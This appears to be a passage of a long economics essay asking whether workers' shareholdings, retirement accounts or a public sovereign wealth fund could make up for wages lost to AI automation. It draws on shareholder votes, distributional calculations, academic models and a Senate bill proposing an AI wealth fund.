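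United for Respect, a workers' organisation that owns Walmart shares, filed the proposal. At the meeting in June, an overnight worker from Spokane said that AI-driven standards were causing "injuries, burnout, and high turnover", Brown and Tabassum reported for Reuters. Walmart (2026) announced the same day that, in a preliminary count, the proposal had received about 4.95% of the votes.

The founder's descendants, the Waltons, own around 45% of Walmart, or about half of the shares represented at the meeting. If they all voted against the proposal, roughly a tenth of the other votes supported it. The three largest index managers together hold more than a tenth of the company, so they can't all have voted in favour.

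In the year to June 2024, Vanguard reported supporting none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, and BlackRock reported supporting about 4% of such proposals worldwide. Both said many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for information that companies already published.

Glass Lewis likewise suggests that shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. Investors who vote against a proposal may therefore still care about workers. But the Walmart proposal asked only for a report, prepared at reasonable cost and without confidential information, and about 95% of the votes still went against it.

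## Would today's shareholdings make up for lost wages?

Shareholders have so far shown little interest in using their votes to protect workers. A worker whose pay falls because of AI therefore has to rely on the returns from whatever shares they own. When a company saves a dollar on wages, somebody receives that dollar, so these returns could in principle replace the lost pay, but most households own too little stock for that.

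### The break-even rule

Suppose companies replace workers with AI, pay $100 less in wages and earn $100 more in profit. A household breaks even only if its share of the new profits equals its share of the lost wages.

In practice, American shareholders don't receive the whole $100. Companies may pass some of the savings on to customers as lower prices, governments tax the remaining profit, and foreigners own part of the companies. For each dollar of lost wages, a household's net gain is:

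net gain = (1 − q)(1 − t)(1 − f)k + qc − w

- w is the household's share of the lost wages.
- k is its share of the stock that Americans own.
- c is its share of consumer spending.
- q is the fraction of the savings that companies pass on as lower prices.
- t is the corporate tax rate.
- f is the fraction of the stock that foreigners own.

The household breaks even when the result is zero. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats tax and foreign ownership in the same way in its equation for a country's disposable income.

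With a 21% corporate tax rate and foreigners owning 32% of the stock, American owners receive about 54 cents for each dollar of lost wages if prices don't fall. A group that earned 10% of the lost wages then needs nearly 19% of all American-owned stock to break even. Americans as a whole can't break even through their shares, however they divide them.

The formula assumes that total output stays the same. It also leaves out taxes on wages and dividends, and whatever the government does with the corporate tax.

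### Who gains if 5% of GDP moves from wages to profits?

American GDP is about $32 trillion a year, so 5% of it is $1.6 trillion, or roughly an eighth of all wages and salaries. The calculation below applies the rule to a shift of that size, under these assumptions.

- The corporate tax rate is 21%, the federal rate, and prices don't fall.
- The after-tax profit divides among owners as the $100 of listed companies' profit did earlier, with 32% going to foreigners, 62% to American households, and 6% to nonprofits, governments and others.
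- Of the stock in pension plans, the richest tenth of households own 40%, the next 40% own half, and the bottom half own 10%. This treats members of defined-benefit plans as owners, which overstates what they would gain.
- The bottom half earned 25% of the lost wages, the next 40% earned 45%, and the richest tenth earned 30%. This is a rough guess, because wage statistics usually rank people by pay and not by wealth.
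- There are 134 million households.

| Households, by wealth | Lost wages, $ billion | Gain from profits, $ billion | Net change, $ billion | Net change per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 400 | 30 | −370 | −$5,500 |
| Next 40% | 720 | 185 | −535 | −$10,000 |
| Top tenth | 480 | 569 | +89 | +$6,600 |

The average household in the bottom half loses about $6,000 in wages and gains $450 from its shares. American households together get back less than half of what they lose. Foreign shareholders receive $404 billion, and $336 billion goes to corporate tax.

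The guess about wages doesn't affect the main result. The bottom half would break even only if it had earned no more than 1.9% of the lost wages, and the next 40% only if it had earned no more than 11.5%. Both groups earn far larger shares than that. At the lower tax rate of 16.5% that NVIDIA paid, each group's gain from profits would be only about 6% larger.

Even in the top tenth, many households might lose. The richest 1% would receive profits worth about 18% of the lost wages, and the next 9% would receive about 17%. That next 9% includes lawyers, doctors and managers who earn much of their income by working. The group probably earns more than 17% of the wages that would be lost, in which case it would lose on average too.

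The government could use the extra corporate tax to compensate workers, but it would also lose the income and payroll taxes on the missing wages. If it had collected 25 cents of each wage dollar, it would lose $400 billion in those taxes and gain $336 billion in corporate tax, plus any tax shareholders pay on their dividends and gains. Workers would lose $400 billion less in take-home pay than the table suggests, because they would no longer pay that tax. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI could reduce revenue from taxes on labour just as the need for social spending rises.

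Job losses would also fall less evenly than these averages suggest. If AI eliminates one job in eight, most workers lose nothing and a few lose their whole salary. A bookkeeper who had earned $50,000 and owned the bottom half's average stake would get back $450.

### What if half the savings went into lower prices?

Competition may force companies to pass on part of what they save. Suppose that half of the $1.6 trillion goes into lower prices. Suppose also that the bottom half of households do 30% of consumer spending, the next 40% do 45%, and the top tenth do 25%.

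| Households, by wealth | Lost wages, $ billion | Gain from lower prices, $ billion | Gain from profits, $ billion | Net change per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 400 | 240 | 15 | −$2,200 |
| Next 40% | 720 | 360 | 92 | −$5,000 |
| Top tenth | 480 | 200 | 284 | +$300 |

Lower prices eliminate about 60% of the bottom half's loss and nearly all of the top tenth's gain. A dollar of lower prices is worth 30 cents to the bottom half, while a dollar of extra profit is worth less than 2 cents. For these households, strong competition between companies is worth about 16 times as much as the shares they own. On these assumptions, they would neither gain nor lose overall if companies passed on about 82% of the savings.

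Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using certain leading AI models has already dropped by more than 99%. But the companies that buy AI services benefit first, and their customers gain only if those companies compete on price. AI may also do little to lower rents, which take up a large part of many poorer households' budgets.

### How does property income compare with wages today?

The US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey records property income (interest, dividends and rent) alongside wages, but it doesn't count gains that remain in a share price or a 401(k) as income. An estimate based on the shares people own includes more of what they could spend.

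The next table is based on the roughly $57 trillion of equities and mutual funds that households held in late 2025. The calculation assumes that each household can spend 3% of its holding a year, the same rate that Norway's fiscal rule allows. The table divides about $13 trillion of American wages and salaries in the proportions used above.

| Households, by wealth | Average holding | 3% of the holding | Average wages | Share income as % of wages |
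|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $9,400 | $280 | $49,000 | 0.6% |
| Next 40% | $128,000 | $3,800 | $109,000 | 3.5% |
| Top tenth | $3.7 million | $110,000 | $291,000 | 38% |

The average household in the bottom half could therefore replace about two days' pay a year. The table includes IRAs but leaves out 401(k)s and promised pensions, which matter most to the middle group but don't change the result for the bottom half. Even counting 401(k)s, the minority of bottom-half households that owned stock in 2019 could have spent only about $330 a year on average at the same 3% rate.

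Data that rank households by income show a smaller gap in the same direction. In the Alaskan census figures discussed earlier, investments provided about three times as large a percentage of income for the richest tenth as for everyone else, before counting the state's dividend. Such data usually leave out unspent gains on shares, which go mostly to the rich.

British employees show a similar pattern. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses data on 28,588 employees from a survey covering 2016 to 2020. The top tenth by income depended least on wages, had the most wealth, and kept the largest proportion of it in risky, high-return assets such as shares.

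### Has AI lowered wages or the labour share so far?

The labour share in the United States was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures cited in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026). Hourly pay fell by 0.5% in that quarter after inflation, while output per hour was 2.9% higher than a year earlier. These figures would be consistent with AI moving income from wages to profits, but pay can also fall for a quarter because consumer prices jump, and the labour share began to fall long before today's AI. In American companies outside finance, the capital share rose from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014, according to the series used in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022).

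Studies that try to isolate the effect of AI disagree. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions. That is the most direct evidence of a shift from wages to capital. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews several other studies, which looked at jobs and earnings instead.

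- Humlum and Vestergaard found in 2025 that workers had adopted chatbots quickly, with only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years.
- Bonfiglioli and others found that AI adoption had reduced employment in American local labour markets.
- Albanesi and others found that European occupations more exposed to AI had gained jobs, mainly in high-skilled work, before generative AI arrived.

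These results can all be true, because the studies cover different places, periods and kinds of AI, and measure different things. For example, a worker's pay can stay the same while the labour share falls, if profits grow faster than wages.

Shareholders may already have gained. Ruan cites Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that investors paid more in 2023 for companies with greater exposure to generative AI.

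The current evidence therefore doesn't show that AI has moved anything like 5% of American GDP from wages to profits. It is also of little use for judging the AI agents of 2026. Only 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, according to census figures that Bayraktar cites, though these firms employed 32% of workers.

Forecasts are much more dramatic, but they are not evidence of what has happened. Barhoumi and colleagues describe an exercise in which experts considered two five-year scenarios of rapid technical progress. In one, regulation and slow-moving organisations held back adoption, while in the other, AI spread quickly through services and industry and many workers lost their jobs early on. The experts expected large but unequal gains in both.

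In estimating the current position, Bayraktar assumes that each dollar of extra AI profit costs exposed workers 2.5 cents in wages and adds half a cent to workers' income more broadly. Extra spending by shareholders adds 1.6 cents. The total is slightly negative, but it would turn positive if exposed workers lost 2.1 cents instead of 2.5. The 1.6-cent figure is more informative because it comes from data on who owns shares and how much they spend when their wealth rises. It is low because most of the gain goes to the richest tenth, who spend less than one cent of each extra dollar of wealth.

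### Why automation can raise the return on wealth

The break-even calculation treats automation as a one-off transfer. Moll and colleagues argue that automation can also permanently raise the return on wealth, which makes large fortunes grow faster.

Companies that automate need more capital. If savers will supply any amount of it at the same return, the extra capital eventually pushes the return back to its old level, and workers receive all of the gains in productivity. But if savers supply more only at a higher return, the owners of capital keep part of the gains. In the simplest version of the model, the result is:

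r − ρ = pσα

Here r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and p is the yearly chance that a household loses its fortune. σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time, and α is the capital share after depreciation. If p is 4%, σ is 2 and automation raises α from 20% to 30%, the return on wealth rises by 0.8 percentage points. That increase makes a family that reinvests its returns for decades much richer but does nothing for a family without savings.

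Moll and colleagues applied a fuller version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1980 to 2014. They assumed that automation caused the whole rise in the capital share over that period, and that it cut the cost of each automated task by 30%. They then compared incomes after the economy had fully adjusted.

| Households, by income | Change in income |
|---|---|
| Below the median | Down 5% to 10% |
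| 50th to 80th percentile | Little change |
| Between the top 1% and the top 0.5% | Up about 20% |
| Top 0.1% | Up about 55% |

In this model, every group received more income from capital. For the lower half, the extra income did not make up for the fall in wages, because these households had few assets and kept them in bonds and other safe investments. The real wage of a worker at the 25th percentile fell by 10%.

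The model's results depend heavily on how readily savers supply capital. When Moll and colleagues assumed that savers would supply any amount at the same return, incomes rose by 10% to 18% at every level. Their estimates of actual returns support the less optimistic assumption that savers supply more capital only if returns rise. The return on wealthy investors' portfolios has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s, even though interest rates on safe bonds have fallen.

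The assumption that automation caused the whole rise in the capital share is harder to defend. Companies may also have gained more power to raise prices, as Moll and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, that would increase inequality at the top in a similar way, but automation would be responsible for less of it. The model also shows a productivity gain of only about 2%. If AI raises productivity by much more, wages could rise even while the capital share grows.

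### What if AI replaces the best-paid workers?

AI can do different jobs from those that earlier automation could do. In the British data, about 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The people most likely to lose wages therefore often own the most shares, which is the best argument for today's shareholdings as insurance.

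Rockall and colleagues, two of whom work at the International Monetary Fund, adapted the model from *Uneven Growth* to study this. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything.

| Technology | Change in wage inequality | Change in wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs | +2.05 points | +6.89 points |
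| AI, if it only replaces workers | −1.73 points | +7.18 points |

AI makes wages more equal here because it takes over tasks from well-paid workers, while productivity gains raise other workers' pay. But wealth becomes much less equal, because the return on capital rises and well-paid workers own most of the capital. If AI also makes some highly paid workers more productive, their wages fall less, so wage inequality narrows by less or not at all.

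To repeat the American calculation with losses of this kind, suppose that the richest tenth bear half of the $1.6 trillion loss in wages, the next 40% bear 40%, and the bottom half bear 10%. The bottom half then loses $160 billion in wages and still gains $30 billion from profits, a net loss of about $1,900 per household. The top tenth now also has a net loss, of $231 billion. Its shares replace about 70% of its lost wages, compared with 19% for the bottom half.

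Rockall and colleagues also estimated that a 15% tax on capital would lower the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but reduce output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. These losses are very large for a tax of that size, and they come from a version of the model in which companies choose how much AI to adopt and cut back sharply when capital becomes more expensive. A government should not expect exactly these losses, but the result shows that a tax meant to help workers can also reduce their pay.

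### Would it help if Americans owned all the shares?

Foreign owners receive about a third of the after-tax profit in the American calculation, but keeping that money at home would do little to make up for lost wages. If American households and institutions owned all the stock in their present proportions, the average household in the bottom half would gain about $670 from profits instead of $450, and would still lose about $5,300 overall.

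Bayraktar tested this using a model of households that differ in skill and wealth. In a deliberately harsh scenario, automation replaces many low-skilled tasks, makes older equipment obsolete and makes it harder for workers to move into skilled jobs. Raising the share of automation profits that domestic households own from zero to 60% increased total consumption by only 1.5%. It didn't protect exposed workers with little wealth, because most of the additional profit went to households that already owned capital.

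Keeping profits in the country can even increase inequality. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares a country whose AI belongs to foreigners, based on Britain, with one whose AI belongs to its own residents, based on the United States. In the British case, foreigners reinvest their profits and end up owning nearly 70% of the country's capital. In the American case, a small group of residents receives the profits, so inequality between residents is higher. British workers hardly benefit from their country's lower inequality, which arises only because the richest owners live abroad. The American government, however, can tax the owners who live there, and in the simulation a 5% wealth tax brings inequality down to about the British level.

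*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds that a shift of income towards capital favours older households with assets over younger ones that depend on work.

### What if capital does nearly all the work?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider what happens if AI and robots can eventually do all work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because building more machines without more workers lowered the return on machines and raised wages. A worker gets little use from a third hammer, for example. If robots can operate the machines, extra capital remains useful without extra workers, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

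In the first scenario, everyone would hold their wealth in the same fund of all American capital. As wages disappeared, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The Gini coefficient for income would rise from 42 to about 75, higher than the record of 63 that South Africa reached in 2014.

They expect the real outcome to be worse, because people own different kinds of capital. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce AI or robots. The Gini coefficient for ownership of listed shares is already above 90. Rich investors may also pull further ahead by saving more and by investing in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

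Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but objects to concluding that the share will reach 100%. Labour's share can fall to zero in two ways. AI could be a perfect substitute for people, so that nobody is relatively better at anything. Or capital could grow without limit, which requires its return to stay permanently above the return investors need.

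He thinks rapid progress in AI makes that second condition harder to meet. If new models and chips make old ones obsolete so quickly that equipment loses 30% of its value a year, and savers want a return of 3%, each new machine must earn at least 33% of its cost every year. Once returns fall below that, investors stop adding capital. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%, with people still earning wages.

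Albrecht also doubts that taxing capital, the remedy Trammell and Patel prefer, would help workers before that point. If savers respond to the tax by investing less, workers have fewer machines to work with and their wages fall. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would slow growth, but they see almost no other way to limit inequality once work has lost its value.

Albrecht's main objection is persuasive, since nothing guarantees that the capital share will reach 100%. But even if it stops well short of that, a worker without shares needs a lot of growth to maintain their income. National income would have to double to keep total wages the same if the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, and triple if it fell to 20%. If growth were slower, existing shareholdings would make up for little of the lost wages.

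Growiec and colleagues connect the disagreement to whether any essential work still requires people. In their model, if some essential work does, workers move into it and become scarce relative to AI. The labour share then eventually recovers, though the transition could be long. If AI can do all essential work, the labour share falls towards zero and a household's income depends almost entirely on how much capital it owns. The model describes the direction of these changes but not their speed or size.

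It also suggests that the kind of AI company people own may matter. Software is easy to copy, so its share of income eventually shrinks, while chips, data centres and robots remain scarce and receive most of the income. In that case, a worker with a broad index fund might do better than one who owned only an AI developer, but would still need a large amount in the fund.

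## Do gains in share prices reach workers when they need money?

The balance in a worker's index fund rises and falls with share prices. In the comparison of wages with share income, returns were treated as money that owners can spend every year. But a higher share price gives workers more to spend only when they sell, and those who are still saving have to pay the higher price for the shares they buy.

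### Why is a higher price not the same as a higher income?

If a company pays its shareholders the same amount every year, the price of a share is:

price = yearly payout ÷ required return

The required return is the yearly return that investors demand before they buy a share. If they require 5%, a share that pays $5 a year costs $100. The price doubles to $200 if investors start to expect a payout of $10. It also doubles if they start to accept a return of 2.5%, but then the payout is still $5.

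Suppose a share that pays $5 a year rises from $100 to $200, either because profits doubled or because the return investors require halved. Someone who already owned the share has $200 in either case. Before the rise, a new saver could have spent $200 on two shares and received $10 a year. Now $200 buys one share, which pays $10 a year if profits caused the rise and only $5 if the required return did. Higher profits therefore leave new savers no better off, and a lower required return halves what each dollar they save earns.

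The table applies this to three people, with all amounts after inflation.

- The worker of 25 owns no shares and saves $5,000 a year until 65.
- The worker of 45 owns $100,000 of shares and also saves $5,000 a year until 65.
- The retiree is 65 and owns $400,000 of shares.
- All three spend their savings in equal yearly amounts over the 20 years after they turn 65.
- Share prices double overnight. The return from then on is 5%, or 2.5% if a lower required return caused the doubling.

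| Yearly spending in retirement | Prices don't change | Prices double because of higher expected profits | Prices double because of a lower required return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker of 25 | $48,500 | $48,500 | $21,600 |
| Worker of 45 | $34,600 | $55,800 | $29,200 |
| Retiree | $32,100 | $64,200 | $51,300 |

The retiree gains either way. The 45-year-old worker gets the same $100,000 gain at first in both cases, but ends up poorer if the required return has fallen, because their savings earn half as much over the next 20 years of work and then in retirement. The 25-year-old worker never gains. If companies raised their profits by cutting wages, that worker loses pay and gets nothing back through shares.

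But the cause of the rise doesn't affect how much someone gets by selling at once. If the 45-year-old worker loses their job the next day and sells everything, the shares bring in $200,000 before tax.

AI could raise or lower the required return. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a lot, and that their saving lowers the interest rate over time. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) suggests that investors may instead demand a higher return for holding shares, because so much now depends on AI that they find it hard to spread their risk. That would push share prices down, which would hurt the retiree and help the 25-year-old worker.

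### Who gained from rising prices in Norway?

Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues, in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, estimated such gains and losses from records of financial transactions across Norway from 1994 to 2019. Their formula counts a gain only when somebody trades:

gain = present value of (net sales × price deviation)

The price deviation is the part of the price that comes from prices rising faster than dividends, or rents for houses, since the mid-1990s. If prices have doubled relative to dividends, the deviation is 50%, so a person who sells $10,000 of shares gains $5,000 and the buyer loses the same amount. A person who never trades gains nothing.

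| Norwegians | Average gain or loss, in 2011 dollars |
|---|---|
| Aged 15 or younger at the end of 1993 | −$13,000 |
| Aged 30 or older at the end of 1993 | +$22,000 |
| Wealthiest 1% | +$73,000 |
| At the 10th percentile of wealth | about 0 |

Higher prices made almost everyone richer on paper, adding an average of 16.4% to total wealth, which here includes future earnings. But the average gain by the trading formula was 0.0% of total wealth, ranging from a 30% loss at the 1st percentile to a 27% gain at the 99th.

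Norwegian households as a group came out slightly ahead, at the expense of their government, whose sovereign wealth fund was still buying and had to pay the higher prices. Fagereng and colleagues point out that households will eventually bear this cost through lower transfers or higher taxes. Like the 25-year-old worker, a public fund that is still growing has to pay more for shares when prices rise.

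These results are stronger evidence about houses than about shares, because young Norwegians lost mainly from buying homes. The formula also holds dividends and rents constant, so it describes price gains that come from a fall in the required return. When dividends rise as well, everyone who holds the shares gains, including people who never sell. Still, *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality*, by Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues, also found that when interest rates fell in the United States, young people with little wealth lost the most and wealthy older people gained.

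### Did the American share boom hurt a typical household?

Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2023) concluded in *The End of Privilege* that the boom in American share prices left a representative household worse off, even though higher profits seem to explain most of the boom and should have benefited everyone who owned shares.

In one economic model, households in the United States and the rest of the world own shares in each other's companies. Companies can charge more than their costs, and the difference goes to shareholders. The model was fitted to quarterly data from 1990 to 2022. If Americans had owned all their own companies, the rise in profits would have had only a small effect on the representative American household, because higher income from shares would have largely offset lower wages. With foreign ownership at its actual level, the household lost a great deal in the model.

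The value of American companies rose by 150% of GDP in about a decade, according to figures that Atkeson and colleagues presented in 2021. Foreigners held roughly 30% of the shares, so they gained about 45% of GDP. Americans also owned foreign shares, but those did not boom. NBER's *Explaining the Decline of the US' Net Foreign Asset Position* (2022) puts foreigners' share of the extra profits at 1.3% of GDP a year. At today's GDP, that is about $3,100 per American household. The 1.3% figure also implies that total profits rose by a little over 4% of GDP, close to the 5% shift in the earlier break-even calculation.

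The cause of the shift is less certain. In the model, the shift comes from companies' greater power over prices. But in the American Economic Association's *Understanding the US net foreign asset position* (2025), Atkeson left open whether monopoly power or technology was responsible for the fall of 8 to 10 percentage points in workers' share of corporate output. Whether the cause was monopoly power or technology matters little to a household that depends on wages.

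The estimate probably understates the harm to a typical household, which owns far less stock than the representative one in the model.

### Can a laid-off worker get at the money?

American workers with a 401(k) generally pay an extra 10% tax, on top of ordinary income tax, on money they take out before age 59½. The main exception for people who lose their jobs lets anyone who leaves an employer in or after the year they turn 55 draw on that employer's 401(k) without the extra tax. The exception doesn't apply to IRAs, so a worker laid off at 57 who moves the whole account to an IRA has to wait until 59½ to avoid the extra tax.

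A younger worker who is laid off can withdraw money from a retirement account, but at a cost. Suppose a 45-year-old's account has doubled from $15,000 to $30,000. If the worker withdraws it all and pays 12% income tax plus the extra 10% tax on early withdrawals, $23,400 is left. Of that, $11,700 comes from the gain, which is about 12 weeks' pay on a salary of $50,000. If the worker had instead left the $30,000 invested at a 5% annual return, it would have grown to about $80,000 by age 65.

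Workers whose pay falls but who keep their jobs often have less access than those who are laid off. While they work for the employer, they usually need the plan to offer one of these routes:

- A hardship withdrawal for an urgent need, such as medical bills, a funeral, or rent to prevent an eviction. A pay cut alone doesn't normally qualify, and the extra 10% usually still applies.
- An emergency withdrawal of up to $1,000 a year without the extra tax. A worker who doesn't repay it may have to wait three years for another.
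- A loan of up to half the balance, with a maximum of $50,000. If the worker then loses the job, the plan can demand repayment and treat any unpaid amount as a withdrawal.

In plans that Vanguard administers, 4.8% of members took a hardship withdrawal in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Easier rules may explain part of that increase.

Many people empty their retirement accounts when they leave a job. Yanwen Wang, Muxin Zhai and John Lynch studied about 162,000 American workers who left their employers between 2014 and 2016. About 41% took cash out of their 401(k), and most of those took everything. The study includes people who resigned, so the rate among laid-off workers may well be higher, since people moving straight to another job need the money less. Employers can also pay out balances of $1,000 or less without asking the worker.

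When a worker's pay stops, so do their retirement contributions and any employer match. Someone with no earnings generally can't contribute to an IRA either, unless a working spouse qualifies them. If the 45-year-old worker in the earlier example is out of work for the first two years, the $10,000 in missed contributions reduces their balance at 65 by nearly $25,000. Long unemployment therefore reduces a worker's stake in AI companies even if they withdraw nothing from the account.

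A member of a defined-benefit plan usually keeps the pension earned so far but can't draw it before the plan's retirement age. Australian workers have far larger stakes than most, but they also face strict limits on early withdrawals. A person below retirement age who has received government income support for 26 weeks in a row can usually withdraw up to A$10,000 a year for severe hardship.

### Do AI shares insure a worker against AI?

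AI shares would act as insurance against job loss if they rose when AI took jobs. Marginal Revolution notes that the risks to people's portfolios and to their earning power may partly offset each other.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this with a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI, which Chen calls a singularity. In the main example, the leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary investors' share of it, so they consume 25% less. AI companies' dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level and other companies' dividends to 1.2 times theirs, so AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

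AI shares pay most when investors are poorest, so investors will pay extra for them.

| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of dividends | Price of other shares, as a multiple of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The extra price of AI shares is in effect an insurance premium. If the chance of a leap is 1%, $100 of AI shares pays $3.80 a year until the leap comes, compared with $7.50 from other shares. The insurance is worth less if some leaps would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to collect. If each leap has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends.

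Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline. He says one proposition, on when households would block AI development, is wrong as written, but the pricing results don't depend on it. The model's numbers are chosen rather than estimated, which is a more serious limit for this purpose. Technology shares have outpaced the wider market since 2015, as the model would imply, but higher earnings could explain that just as well.

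Even in the model, the insurance is only partial. Founders and early backers hold much of the AI capital, and some of it will belong to companies that don't exist yet, so the public can't buy it. If private companies take most of the profit, listed shares may barely rise while jobs disappear. Chen thinks government transfers could fill this gap if AI made the economy much larger. In an extreme example, output grows tenfold while ordinary investors' consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners would raise those investors' consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted.

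Shares and jobs can also fall together, as they might in the AI crash that Norway's fund has modelled. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, found that companies which invest more in AI become more sensitive to movements in the whole stock market, but found no such effect for investment in robots or other information technology. In an ordinary recession, when many people lose jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, shares in companies that invest heavily in AI would tend to fall further than most.

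Layoffs may also reduce profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes an economy in which dismissed workers end up in worse-paid jobs and spend less. A company that cuts staff bears only a fraction of the lost sales and its competitors bear the rest, so companies together automate too much. In the earlier estimate, though, lost sales offset only about a quarter of what listed companies saved on wages, so weak demand alone seems unlikely to turn their gain into a loss.

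Workers may need money when share prices are low, even if AI companies do well in the long run. If AI shares halve before they recover, a worker who loses a job at the low point and has to sell gets half the earlier price and misses the recovery. And because today's prices already reflect expected profits, new buyers are insured only if AI companies do better than investors expect.

Shares are worse insurance for people who work at AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that some employees at technology companies have paper gains of 20 times or more on their shares. Drucker's objection to owning shares in one's employer applies to them, since they could lose their jobs and savings at the same time.

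Most people don't hold shares as insurance against losing work to automation. Gomes, Jansson and Karabulut (2024), in *Do Robots Increase Wealth Dispersion?*, found that households more exposed to automation at work moved money out of the stock market and ended up with less wealth as a result. Their caution is reasonable, because people whose jobs are at risk may soon need the money. But it leaves the workers most threatened by automation with the smallest claim on its profits.

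### How large a holding would insure a median wage?

The median American job paid about $50,000 a year in 2024. The next table shows how much a worker would need in AI shares for the gain alone to replace that wage, leaving the original savings for retirement. It ignores tax. In the last column the shares rise to 3.2 times their old price, in line with AI dividends in Chen's example.

| Pay to replace | Holding needed if AI shares double | Holding needed if they rise to 3.2 times their price |
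|---|---|---|
| One year | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Five years | $250,000 | $114,000 |
| Permanently, spending 3% of the gain a year | $1.67 million | $758,000 |

If AI shares halved instead, the worker with $250,000 would lose $125,000, or two and a half years' pay.

Most workers own AI shares through a broad fund, so a rise in those shares gives them less protection against losing their jobs. If AI companies make up 30% of the fund and their shares double while the others don't move, a worker needs to start with about $833,000 in the fund to gain five years' pay. The average household in the bottom half has $9,400 in shares and funds outside its workplace pensions, and would gain $2,800, about three weeks of the median wage. The average household in the next 40% has $128,000 and would gain about nine months' pay.

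Shares are also an expensive way to insure against losing a job, because the gains go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, whether or not they lose their work. Ordinary insurance pays the people who suffer the loss. If AI eliminated one in every eight median-paid jobs, replacing half the lost pay would cost each remaining worker about $3,600 a year. A worker who put $5,000 a year into AI shares would need 50 years to buy $250,000 of them at today's prices.

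## How large a public fund would be needed, and how could it be built?

Few workers could save enough to insure their wages by buying AI shares. A government could instead build one fund and divide its income equally among everybody, including people with no savings. The fund would have to be enormous to replace a noticeable part of the country's wages.

### The required size

A fund that is meant to last can spend only a small percentage of its value each year. The size it needs is therefore:

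fund = yearly income wanted ÷ payout rate

A fund that pays out 4% a year must hold $25 for each dollar of yearly income it provides. American wages and salaries come to about $13 trillion a year, so replacing 10% of them would cost $1.3 trillion a year. The next table compares the fund needed for this with the $74 trillion of shares that American households owned in June 2026, including those in pensions.

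| Payout rate | Fund needed per dollar of yearly income | Fund needed to replace 10% of pay | Compared with all household shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as in Norway | $33 | $43 trillion | 59% |
| 4% | $25 | $32.5 trillion | 44% |
| 5%, as in Alaska | $20 | $26 trillion | 35% |

The $32.5 trillion fund would be about 13 times the size of Norway's. It would pay each of 340 million residents $3,800 a year. That would replace less than 8% of the salary of a bookkeeper who lost a $50,000 job, because most of the money would go to people who had lost no income. Paying every resident $1,000 a month would take a fund of $102 trillion, more than the value of all the shares that American households own.

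A government could build the fund gradually. If it puts in the same amount C each year and reinvests all the returns at a yearly rate r, then after n years:

fund = C × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ r

One percent of American GDP is about $320 billion a year. The table shows how long contributions of that size would take to build a fund that could replace 10% of pay by paying out 4% of its value each year. Norway's fund has earned 4.3% a year after inflation, and American shares have earned roughly 7% over the very long run. In the last column, the contributions grow with the economy, but so do the wages that the fund has to replace.

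| Yearly return after inflation | Years needed if GDP and wages don't grow | Years needed if both grow by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 41 | 56 |
| 7% | 31 | 37 |

After ten years at 4%, the fund would hold $3.8 trillion and could pay each resident about $450 a year. A fund built this way would pay almost nothing to workers who lose their jobs in the next few years, so some politicians would rather start with existing wealth.

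### Senator Sanders's levy in shares

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the largest of these proposals on 18 June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

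According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the levy would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would hand over the shares 90 days after the bill became law, and companies that reached the threshold later would do so then. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI, so the public would own half of Amazon's AI business, for example, but none of its grocery delivery business.

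In effect, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

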